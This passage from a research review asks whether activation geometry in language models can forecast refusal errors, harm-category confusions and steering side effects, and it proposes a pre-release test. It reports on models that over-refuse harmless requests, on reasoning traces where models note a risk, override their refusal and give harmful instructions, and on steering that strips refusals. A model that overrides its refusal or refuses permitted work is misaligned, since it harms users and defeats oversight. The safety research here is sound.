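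The samples are very small. At the 95% confidence level, six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, and zero out of 20 with a rate as high as 17%. Hauke and colleagues also warn that the descriptions may reflect the second model's own knowledge rather than Gemma's activations.

*HARC* (2026) introduces a fine-tuning method that couples a model's harm and refusal directions. If the method works as intended, the geometry of the model's harm representations should better predict which requests it refuses. The model would still miss harms when it fails to represent a request as harmful.

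### Mistaking one kind of request for another

A category error can also occur without a confusion in the activations. In the experiment by Maskey and colleagues, the translation requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused had activations that lay among those of the translations it completed. A model could likewise refuse to translate a threat without representing the task as writing a threat.

The best data on confusions between kinds of harm come from safety classifiers. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to sort prompts into seven harm categories, using Llama Guard 3's labels for about 97,000 prompts. The classifiers usually erred by labelling a harmful prompt as safe rather than as the wrong kind of harm. They did especially badly on harmful advice and mixed up violent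 and nonviolent crime.

For missed harms, this suggests that the distance from each harm to harmless requests matters more than the distances between harms. But the choice of categories affects the result. Cruz Filho and colleagues merged some harms, such as violence and weapons, because they shared features. This removed some likely confusions before the test. Their classifiers can also give a prompt two labels or none, whereas the similarity-choice model assumes exactly one response.

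*HINTBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, detecting and classifying rule violations by AI agents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed more than 48% of procedural violations and labelled about 16% as goal violations.

Other category errors concern what a person is doing with harmful words. Someone may quote a hateful statement to rebut it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that systems often misclassify such replies as hateful. Teaching the systems to distinguish using a hateful statement from quoting it reduced these errors. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes many of its classifier's false alarms to individual words in short messages such as "Like a gun?", but it also found that many apparent errors came from doubtful labels.

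Whether someone intends a harm or is only asking about it also affects classification. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that training classifiers to account for intent improves their results.

No published study appears to have compared a model's confusion matrix for harm categories, or its errors about quotation or intent, with the distances between that model's representations, so it is unknown whether geometry can forecast category errors.

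Researchers can measure the distances. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 harm categories by comparing harmful prompts with matched harmless ones, then removed the part along a general harm direction. Suppose general harm is (1, 0, 0), fraud is (4, 1, 0) and weapons is (4, 0, 1). The cosine between fraud and weapons is 16/17, or 0.94. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Removing the shared part could reveal differences between harms that look almost identical in raw cosines, as the 55 kinds of harm did in the study by Shah and colleagues.

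However, the remaining directions weren't independent of general harm. Steering along them usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, even though they were perpendicular to it where the researchers added them.

A model's internal features may also not match a developer's categories. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) assigned a Llama model's features to harm categories according to which prompts activated them. These labels matched human annotators' labels 13.42% of the time. Low agreement isn't surprising, because the annotators could choose several categories or none and the sample included randomly selected features. It is still a reason to check what a feature represents before using it to predict a particular category error.

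### Distinct directions and indistinct behaviour

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use had a cosine near 0 in each of two models. Noise can't explain this, because directions for the same risk, computed from separate halves of the data, had cosines of 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other. But even a reliable cosine near 0 doesn't show how often a model mistakes one risk for the other.

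*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct check. It collects 1,018 passages of reasoning that four open models wrote in response to harmful prompts, and labels each of the 56,931 sentences with one of 16 behaviours. These include acknowledging a risk, overriding an impulse to refuse, explaining a harmful technique and advising on how to conceal it.

Kakkar and colleagues then computed a direction for each behaviour from the activations. In QwQ-32B, one of the four models, a method called a recursive feature machine produced several pairs of nearly perpendicular directions, including those for acknowledging a risk and overriding a refusal. The researchers also used this method and two simpler ones to classify sentences kept out of training. The table gives the results for QwQ-32B. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each behaviour and averages the scores,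 so rare behaviours count as much as common ones.

| Method | Macro F1 | Correct behaviour ranked first | Correct behaviour in top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 0.50 | 67% | 98% |
| Difference in means | 0.42 | 55% | 87% |
| Recursive feature machine | 0.33 | 53% | 90% |

Perpendicular directions can produce this many errors because the cosine between two directions doesn't measure how much individual sentences vary. Suppose 16 behaviours have perpendicular directions, and the average sentence for each lies 1 unit along its own direction. If sentences vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, choosing the behaviour with the highest score is right only 26% of the time. If the averages lie at 3 units instead, it is right 87% of the time, although every cosine is still 0. Accuracy also depends on the number of behaviours. With only two, and averages at 1 unit,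 it is 76%.

Some of the errors probably come from the labels. A sentence saying that an activity is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, but as an empty disclaimer if harmful instructions follow. The methods scored each sentence separately, so they often lacked the context that determined its label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned most of the labels after people had labelled a small sample.

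These errors come from classifiers that read the activations, and the reasoning model may not make them. The models' own behaviour is another reason not to rely on distinct directions. The passages contain 2,919 sentences that acknowledge a risk, yet all but 12 of the 1,018 passages also contain steps towards carrying out the harm. Kakkar and colleagues selected only passages that were at least partly harmful, so we can't tell from their data how often acknowledging a risk leads a model to refuse. But the data do show that a model can represent a warning in a distinct direction and still give the harmful instructions.

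## Can concept directions forecast how one behaviour will affect another?

Developers steer a model by adding a concept direction to its activations. They usually want to strengthen or weaken one behaviour, but other behaviours often change as well. For example, a model steered towards shorter answers might stop expressing uncertainty. A common assumption is that steering towards one behaviour will also strengthen behaviours with similar directions. This resembles the idea that a model confuses concepts that lie close together, but it is easier to test. Researchers can steer as many behaviours as they like and record the effect on all the others, whereas a model may confuse most pairs of concepts too rarely to measure.

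The side effects of steering can be positive or negative, unlike the rates in a confusion matrix, which are never negative. Steering may also push activations to points that no real request would reach. A distance that fails to predict side effects might therefore still predict confusions.

### Sixty-seven behaviours in one table

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects in three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their 67 behaviours include asking clarifying questions, adding humour, detecting harmful intent and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one encouraging the behaviour and the other suppressing it, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at a middle layer.

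They then steered each model on 96 prompts, 16 from each of six categories, including coding problems, emotional messages and questions that sound dangerous. For every behaviour and prompt, they used five steering strengths and generated four responses at each, which gave just over 128,000 responses per model (67 × 96 × 5 × 4). A separate language model scored each response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

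The results form a cross-effect matrix, whose rows are the steered behaviours and whose columns are the measured ones. The cell for the effect of behaviour i on behaviour j is

Δ_ij = w_i × (average slope of j's score against steering strength)

where the average is over the 96 prompts, and w_i is the width of the range of strengths used for behaviour i. Suppose the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02, and on one prompt the score for giving examples rises steadily from 1.8 to 2.2. The slope for that prompt is 0.4 / 0.04 = 10. If the slopes for all 96 prompts average 6, the effect is 0.04 × 6 = 0.24 points.

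Some behaviours hardly responded to their own steering direction, so Ong and colleagues counted only 52, 52 and 47 of the 67 behaviours as usable sources in the three models. They still measured the effects on all 67.

Steering had a statistically significant side effect in between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas a random direction changed scores by about 0.007 points. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clearly explaining its policies raised its initiative score by 1.09 points.

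A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Steering that made a model elaborate more also tended to make it show more initiative, use more examples and give less concise answers. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports something similar in a larger model, where five directions meant for different traits all mainly made the model act more on its own and ask the user fewer questions. The directions for persistence and for handling risk changed this independence more than they changed the traits they were meant for.

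### Similar directions with different effects

Ong and colleagues tested whether cosine similarity predicts side effects by leaving out one behaviour at a time. They fitted a straight line to the cosines and effects of the remaining behaviours, then used it to predict the missing row and column. Raw cosine explained 6% of the variation in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. They also tried several variants, such as whitening the activations first, but even the best explained only 19% to 23%. The best variant also differed between models, so a researcher would already need to know the side effects to choose one.

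The result is poor partly because side effects are often asymmetric, as Tversky found for human similarity judgments. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. A symmetric measure must get one sign wrong in each of these pairs. Adding the response biases from the similarity-choice model wouldn't help, because they multiply each similarity by a positive number, which can't change its sign.

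But asymmetry can't be the whole explanation, because a symmetric measure can still get one sign right in each opposite-signed pair. If it got both signs right in all the remaining pairs, it would predict 87% to 91% of these signs correctly.

Ong and colleagues also tested a common safety check, which measures the cosine between a steering direction and the refusal direction. They found no sign that directions closer to the refusal direction make models refuse more, which the check depends on. The correlation between closeness and the measured effect on refusal was between −0.10 and −0.02. When they adjusted for steering strength, the 95% confidence intervals excluded any correlation above 0.19.

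By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that closeness to the refusal direction was strongly associated with steering's effect on safety in five of six models. It used far fewer directions per model than Ong and colleagues did. It also measured safety under attempts to get around the model's training, whereas Ong and colleagues scored how strictly models handled ordinary and borderline requests. These differences may help explain the conflict, and so may a follow-up. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) found that the standard refusal direction isn't necessarily the part of a steering direction that makes a model less safe. A low cosine with the refusal direction is poor evidence that steering is safe until someone runs both tests on the same directions.

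### Carrying a direction to a later layer

Ong and colleagues then built a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. They trained both of its parts on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model.

The first part is a set of linear probes, one for each behaviour. A probe predicts the judge's score for its behaviour from the activations four or five layers after the point where steering takes place. The second part is a linear map, W, which predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the steering layer. Applying W to a steering direction estimates what the push will look like when it arrives. If v_i is the steering direction for behaviour i and r_j is the probe for behaviour j, the forecast is

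predicted effect of i on j = ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩

The angle brackets denote the dot product. If it is positive, steering towards i should strengthen j, and if it is negative, steering towards i should weaken j.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the direction for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the direction for disclosing uncertainty is (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, which suggests that each should strengthen the other. Suppose also that the layers between this one and a later one turn a point (x, y) into (x − 2y, x + y). At the later layer, the thoroughness probe is (1, 0), which measures the first coordinate, and the uncertainty probe is (0, 1), which measures the second.

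| Steered behaviour | Direction | After the map | Effect on thoroughness | Effect on disclosing uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 1.4) | −1 | +1.4 |

Each direction strengthens its own behaviour. Steering towards thoroughness also strengthens uncertainty disclosure, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure weakens thoroughness, as in Gemma-3-4B. The forecast can be asymmetric because swapping the two behaviours changes both the direction put into the map and the probe used to measure the result.

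*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) points out that a small push changes any later feature by approximately the product of the push and that feature's gradient, which is a general reason to expect a formula of this kind. The gradient measures how strongly the feature responds to a change in each coordinate, and it needn't resemble the direction researchers use to steer the same feature.

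A similar forecast for confusion would propagate the activations for a harmless subject to the layer where the model's response is determined, then apply a refusal probe to them. This would estimate how the model responds to the subject, instead of measuring the angle between the directions for the subject and a harm.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on steered behaviours whose side effects they had left out. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for these behaviours. It includes only the 42, 37 and 46 affected behaviours that the probes could detect reliably in ordinary text.

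| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of the behaviours' written definitions | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Raw cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effect on each behaviour | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Effects copied from the most similar steered behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
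| Highest score that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The map and probe together did better than any other method that needs no steering. They also beat raw cosine when the affected behaviour was the new one, with correlations of 0.27, 0.34 and 0.37, although the difference on Gemma-3-4B could be due to chance. Whitened cosine did about equally well on the two Gemma models in that test. When Ong and colleagues included all 67 behaviours, the map and probe's correlations for a new steered behaviour fell to between 0.22 and 0.30, and the simple average did better on Gemma-3-4B.

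The best method was copying, which assumes that a new behaviour will have the same side effects as the already measured behaviour whose direction has the highest cosine with its own. Its success suggests that behaviours with similar directions tend to have similar effects on other behaviours, even though the angle between two directions is a poor predictor of how the two behaviours affect each other. The equivalent for confusion would be to predict a new subject's errors from the known errors of its nearest neighbour, which might work better than using distances alone.

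The forecast also predicted fairly well whether steering would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Among the tenth of predictions with the largest predicted effects, 68%, 78% and 71% had the right sign in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. But raw cosine got 66%, 75% and 67% right on its own strongest predictions, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The new method's clearer advantage is that it can be applied to more behaviours, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, while cosine needs a working steering direction for it.

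The average effect of other directions on each behaviour predicted the largest side effects of a new direction better than the map and probe did. Ong and colleagues had each method pick the five behaviours that a new direction would change most. Of the behaviours picked using averages, 42% to 54% were among the most strongly affected tenth, compared with 25% to 34% for the map and probe. The behaviour being measured accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, compared with only 5% to 15% for the behaviour being steered. Some behaviours are easy to change by almost any means, much as some responses in the similarity-choice model have a high bias. A developer can calculate these averages only after steering many other behaviours.

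Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Ong and colleagues checked this by steering the models, recording the actual change in activations at the later layer, and applying the same probes to it. The correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, so replacing the map with the actual change clearly helped only on Gemma-3-12B. When they refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70 for behaviours left out of the fitting. The activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

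The results for safety behaviours are weaker. On four core safety behaviours, the forecast's correlation was 0.18 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 in Qwen, compared with 0.04 and 0.10 for the simple average. With only four behaviours to rank each time, these figures are very noisy. On a broader set of ten behaviours, the forecast's correlation fell to 0.11 and 0.07, below the simple average's 0.13 and 0.18.

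All of these figures also depend on the judge model. Its scores agreed closely with those of a second judge model, but less well with those of one of the researchers, who rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. Their agreement met the study's own standard for only four behaviours, including harmful-intent detection.

### Relations that concept directions miss

Asymmetry is also a problem for directions that represent subjects instead of behaviours. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied this in mathematics, where definitions determine how concepts are related. For example, every abelian group is a group, but not every group is abelian. Gangloff drew a graph of such inclusions among 101 mathematical structures and computed a difference-in-means direction for each structure from texts about it.

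The directions reflected how far apart two structures were in the graph. In a 7-billion-parameter model, texts about a structure three steps away from a more general one scored 42% as high on the general structure's direction as texts about the general structure itself. At five steps, they scored 26% as high.

But the directions didn't show which structure included the other. Texts about abelian groups are also about groups, so they should score higher on the direction for groups than texts about groups score on the direction for abelian groups. Across 520 such pairs and four models, this was true only 54% to 59% of the time, which isn't reliably better than chance.

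The distances contained little information beyond simple word statistics. Gangloff repeated the analysis using statistics of the words in the texts and found the same decline with distance. After removing the part of the models' scores that word statistics could explain, Gangloff found no remaining link with distance.

The models did represent the asymmetry elsewhere. Gangloff trained a probe to tell true statements such as "x is a group" from false ones, then tested it on structures left out of training. It ranked true statements above near misses, in which the object belongs to a more general class but not to the one named, about 85% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Even a difference in means captured much of this distinction when Gangloff computed it from questions about particular objects and read the activations at the object's name.

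Many safety concepts are likewise special cases of broader ones. For example, questions about overdosing on a medicine are a minority of all questions about medicines. Directions computed from texts about the two subjects may show that they are close without showing that one is a special case of the other. To predict whether a model will treat the general subject like the dangerous special case, or the reverse, a forecaster may need activations from specific questions instead. Gangloff didn't measure how often models confused the mathematical concepts, so it is unknown whether using these activations would improve a forecast of errors.

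### Which concepts steering can change

Mathematical directions were also poor at steering. In most cases, adding a mathematical direction to the activations hardly changed what the model wrote until the addition was large enough to make the text incoherent. Gangloff compared each concept's direction with the direction that most increases the chance of writing the concept's name. The cosine between them was typically 0.01 to 0.02 for mathematical concepts and averaged 0.06 to 0.09 for emotions. At a cosine of 0.01, the concept's direction has to be 100 times as strong as the name's direction to have the same effect on the chance of writing the name.

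*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) turns a similar idea into a test that researchers can run before steering. The test uses the logit lens, which applies the model's last step, where it chooses the next token, to an earlier layer to see which token would rank first. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the layer passes if the top token is "France". The share of prompts on which the layer passes shows how far the concept at that layer is already in a form the model can turn into words.

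Billa measured this share for 24 concepts, each with two kinds of answer, then steered the models towards one of them. A concept's highest share at any layer predicted how much steering could raise that answer's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The continents concept had a share of about 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts related to odd and even numbers had shares below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

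These correlations partly reflect the many concepts with a share near zero, which steering could hardly change. Among concepts with a share above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. The test can also fail when the target answer is already likely. For gender, the share was 0.50, but steering had almost no effect because the model already gave "she" a probability of about 0.4.

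An ordinary probe was much less useful. Billa's probe classified a concept correctly more than 93% of the time at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Those layers represented the concept, but not in a form that affected the output. This is similar to the cases where a model's activations encoded that a request was harmful and the model answered it anyway.

Other measures of geometry give mixed results. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between the distance separating positive and negative examples and how well steering worked. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering was more effective when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed more closely in the direction of their average. A large distance between two averages may therefore matter less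 than whether individual examples differ consistently and whether the model uses that difference.

Billa's test is hard to apply to safety because it needs single-token answers, such as "France", and recognising a disguised request for self-harm methods doesn't involve naming anything. A small demonstration with refusal was consistent with the main results, but Billa leaves a full test on longer answers to future work.

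How easily steering changes a trait may also matter when a developer steers two traits at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in one model. The two directions interfered destructively in 40 pairs, and in all 40, steering could readily change each trait on its own.

### Side effects on safety tests

Ong and colleagues scored behaviours with a judge model, while Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) mainly used existing safety tests in *SteeringSafety*. They tried five steering methods on three small open models to reduce bias, reduce hallucination or stop the model from refusing. They then measured side effects with 18 datasets covering nine areas, such as bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behaviour.

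They summarised the side effects of each intervention as

entanglement = √[ average of (steered score − unsteered score)² ]

where the average is over all the datasets outside the area they were trying to change. If three scores change by +3, −4 and 0 percentage points, the entanglement is √(25/3), or 2.9 points. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also hides which of them occurred.

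Whichever area the researchers steered, social behaviours (such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation) and moral and political judgments changed the most. Some measures of social behaviour worsened by up to 76%, while entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. This fits Ong and colleagues' finding that the size of a side effect depends mostly on the behaviour it affects.

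Side effects sometimes differed between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left by up to 28% and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right by up to 25%. Removing refusals made Llama-3.1-8B much more biased and worse at moral judgments, but had a negligible effect on both in Qwen-2.5-7B. A developer therefore can't assume that a side effect measured in one model will have the same sign in another. Siu and colleagues didn't compare the side effects with the angles between concept directions, so their results don't show whether geometry could have predicted these effects.

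Stronger steering generally has larger side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found this in two Gemma models. It also found that, after counting a wide range of side effects, no steering method was better overall than prompting the model. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering setting that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions too much. Dropping this limit made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled entanglement.

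They also tried steering only when a prompt's activations had a high enough cosine similarity with a reference direction. For refusal, this kept most of the benefit of stronger steering while reducing the side effects. It worked badly for bias because the prompts about bias were so similar to ordinary instructions that the rule often switched steering on when it shouldn't have. Closeness in activation space caused this confusion between prompts only because the researchers used cosine similarity to tell them apart.

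## How would one test such a forecast before release?

No published study appears to have made a held-out forecast of a language model's confusions. But researchers have used most of the methods needed to test one, and a developer could combine them in the weeks before a release.

### Forty concepts and 1,560 pairs

The developer starts with a list of 40 concepts, 20 harmful and 20 harmless. Many of the harmless ones should share a subject with a harmful one, as questions about medicine doses do with requests for self-harm methods. The model can mistake each concept for any of the 39 others, which gives 40 × 39 = 1,560 directed pairs.

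The test has five steps:

1. Write two sets of prompts for every concept, using different writers or sources so that the sets don't share phrases.
2. Run the first set through the finished model, under the system prompt it will have after release, and measure the distances between concepts at a layer chosen in advance.
3. Save the distances, the formula and a ranking of all 1,560 pairs in a dated file.
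4. Run the second set and count the errors.
5. Fit λ and the response biases of the similarity-choice model to the errors among 32 of the concepts, then predict the errors that involve the other eight.

Step 4 needs a rule for deciding which category the model acted on. Two judge models could label each reply with the kind of request it seems to answer, and the developer could count an error only when the labels match. A bare "I can't help with that" doesn't show which harm the model detected, so the developer would need to record such replies in a separate column and count them towards over-refusal but not towards any pair.

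In step 5, the forecaster has to guess the bias of each new concept, for example by using the average bias of the known concepts. A wrong guess changes the predicted confusion rates, but it doesn't change the predicted ranking of the known concepts by how often the model mistakes them for the new one, or by how often it mistakes the new one for them.

### Holding out whole concepts

Suppose the developer instead hid a random fifth of the pairs. Each concept appears in 78 pairs, 39 in each direction, and about 62 of them would still be visible. If the model often mistakes other subjects for drug requests, the fit would give drug requests a high bias and predict many of the hidden pairs well, even if the distances were random numbers. The fit couldn't estimate such a bias for a subject nobody has tested, because that subject has no visible pairs.

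If the developer holds out eight of the 40 concepts, 992 pairs remain for fitting, 512 pairs contain one new concept and one known one, and 56 contain two new ones. The developer can divide the concepts into five groups of eight and hold out each group in turn, which gives 280 pairs of two new concepts. Near-duplicates, such as two kinds of drug, belong in the same group, because otherwise a forecast could succeed by copying the results for one to the other.

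### A significance test for overlapping pairs

Each concept appears in 78 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. An ordinary significance test would treat the 1,560 pairs as separate observations and greatly overstate the evidence.

A Mantel test, which is a permutation test for distance matrices, avoids this by shuffling the names of the concepts. One shuffle might give self-harm's whole row and column of distances to cooking and cooking's to weapons, while the error table stays the same. After each shuffle, the researcher recalculates the correlation between distances and errors. The p-value is the share of several thousand shuffles that produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

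For example, suppose there are four concepts, A to D, which form six pairs if we ignore the direction of confusion. A and B are close together, C and D are close together, and the other pairs are far apart. The model confuses the two close pairs most often. There are 15 ways to choose two pairs out of six, so if the pairs were independent, this result would have a 7% chance of arising by luck. But shuffling the concept names can only pair A with B, C or D, and the remaining two concepts form the other pair. There are therefore three equally likely pairings, and the correct figure is 33%.

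Distances that only separate harmful concepts from harmless ones might pass the shuffle test without showing which harm the model confuses with which harmless subject. The developer should therefore also run a stricter version that shuffles names separately within the harmful and harmless groups.

### Noise and the number of prompts

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't match the measured errors exactly, because another set of prompts would give somewhat different counts. Split-half reliability shows how well a forecast could do. The developer divides the second set of prompts into random halves, keeping paraphrases of the same request together, and builds an error table from each half. If the two tables have a correlation of r, the reliability of the full table is

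2r / (1 + r)

and the highest correlation a forecast can expect is the square root of that. With r = 0.6, the reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. A forecast with a correlation of 0.45 would then have reached about half of what was possible.

Rare errors lower the highest score a forecast can reach, and current models make few errors. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests when it had no system prompt and 0.34% of them under the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. The same prompt raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled harmlessly from 94.67% to 99.53%. The tests covered 16 policy areas and left out the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production.

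An error rate of 0.5% for one pair is therefore realistic, and perhaps high. The table shows how many prompts it takes to measure a rate that low.

| Aim, if the true error rate is 0.5% | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- |
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one error | 598 |
| An estimate within 0.25 percentage points, with 95% confidence | about 3,060 |
| An 80% chance of telling it apart from a rate of 1% | about 4,700 at each rate |

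If each test used only 100 prompts, the model would make no errors in 61% of tests. But each prompt about a concept tests for all 39 of its possible confusions, so 3,060 prompts per concept would require about 122,000 replies in total. Ong and colleagues generated slightly more than that for each model in their study of steering.

### Simple methods the forecast has to beat

Text similarity could also predict which concepts the model confuses. The developer can measure it by shared words, with a separate model that compares meanings, or by distances in an untrained copy of the model. To find out whether the trained model's geometry adds anything, the developer can remove the part of its distances that text similarity predicts and run the permutation test on the rest.

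Another rival method uses the average error of each category. If one concept in a pair is known, the method predicts that the model will confuse that concept with the new one as often as it does with others. This could work well, because errors tend to cluster in a few subjects. For example, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to slightly fewer harmful requests than Claude Opus 5 did, and Anthropic traces most of that gap to requests about illegal substances. If both concepts are new, the method can only predict the overall average, so it can't rank such pairs.

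A small behavioural pilot may be the hardest baseline to beat. With 50 prompts per concept, the developer has 2,000 replies to read. The pilot would catch at least one error 92% of the time for a pair with an error rate of 5%, but only 22% of the time for a pair with a rate of 0.5%. Geometry could therefore be most useful for confusions too rare for a pilot to find reliably. A fair comparison would give both methods the same computing budget, because measuring activations also means running prompts through the model, although the model doesn't have to write replies.

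The developer could use the same test for a more elaborate geometric forecast, such as one that carries activations to a later layer and applies a refusal probe.

### Asking the model

Asking a model whether it would refuse a request may be a way to forecast its refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request, how confident they were and how harmful the request seemed. Each model then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of its prediction. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, and each had two paraphrases.

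Gondil analysed the predictions with signal detection theory, treating a future refusal as the signal. d' therefore measures how well a model distinguishes requests it will refuse from requests it will answer. A negative c means the model predicts refusal too readily. The last two columns cover requests near the boundary, which the model refused in some wordings and answered in others.

| Model | d' | c | Correct overall | Correct, 20–40% of wordings refused | Correct, 60–80% of wordings refused |
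| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

Llama ranked the requests about as well as the Claude models, but it often predicted refusals that didn't happen. Near the boundary, d' fell to between 0.5 and 2.1, depending on the model.

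Each request had three wordings, so requests near the boundary are those where the model refused one or two of them. Always predicting the more common outcome for each of these requests would be right about 67% of the time. The two Claude models did somewhat better than that, while GPT-5.2 and Llama did little or no better. The test is hard because the model has to predict which wording it will treat differently. Using only three wordings also casts doubt on Gondil's finding that almost no requests had refusal rates between 40% and 60%, since the only possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

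The models predicted refusals more accurately for requests that looked borderline to a person than for those that looked likely to be harmful. Requests labelled "borderline" had a refusal rate of only 0.3%, so predicting that the model would answer was nearly always right. Those labelled "likely harmful" had a refusal rate of 57%, and Sonnet 4 mispredicted 20.7% of them. Accuracy also varied by topic. On hate speech, the Claude models were right at least 98.9% of the time, but GPT-5.2 was right only 82.2% of the time.

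A model's confidence sometimes indicated whether its prediction was right. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest confidence score to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. But GPT-5.2 gave the highest score to 80% of its wrong predictions.

Accuracy also depended on the definition of refusal. Gondil mainly counted partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%.

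These four models are no longer current, but the method is a useful baseline because it doesn't require access to activations. Gondil's version saves little work, because someone still has to write every request and could then send it to the model to see whether it refuses. Self-prediction would be more useful if a model could predict which subjects it confuses from a short description of each, but Gondil didn't test this.

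### What a ranking is worth

A ranking helps a developer choose which pairs to test with contrast prompts, because people write each contrast prompt for a single pair. For example, a question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller tests whether the model mistakes medical questions for self-harm requests. At 598 prompts per pair, testing all 1,560 pairs would take about 933,000 prompts, while testing a tenth of them would take about 93,000. Ordinary prompts don't need a ranking, because each one tests a whole row of the table.

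Suppose 5% of the pairs, or 78, are troublesome. The table shows how many of them a developer would find by testing 156 pairs.

| How the developer chooses 156 pairs | Precision | Troublesome pairs found | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 5% | about 8 | about 70 |
| By a useful ranking | 20% | about 31 | about 47 |
| By a perfect ranking | 50% | 78 | 0 |

The 20% is an assumption, but it lies between the precisions Tian and colleagues got from the last-layer weights of two image classifiers. Those classifiers confused a similar share of pairs.

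With a precision of 20%, the forecast would find four times as many troublesome pairs as random testing, but it would still miss most of them. A developer could use the ranking to decide what to test first, but not to declare the remaining pairs safe.

Geometry's contribution is the number of troublesome pairs its ranking finds beyond those found by the best simple ranking. If text similarity had a precision of 16%, it would find 25 of these pairs, and geometry would find only six more. A gap that small could easily be due to chance in a single model, so the developer would need to repeat the comparison on several models.

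### Closed weights and reasoning

Outsiders can't run this test on most leading models, because measuring activations requires access to the weights. Three of the four models in Gondil's study are closed. An outside researcher could measure distances in an open model instead, but its refusal training was different. It would be better if the developer published the frozen ranking before release and let outsiders count the errors.

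Many models now reason at length before they answer. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 is only available with this reasoning switched on. Activations measured at the end of a request come long before the reply, and the model's representation of the request may change in between. The developer could measure activations after the reasoning instead, but by then the model has mostly worked out its answer, and it would be simpler to read the reply. Some models let users switch reasoning off, so a developer could check how much less accurate the forecast becomes when it is on.

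### Safeguards outside the model

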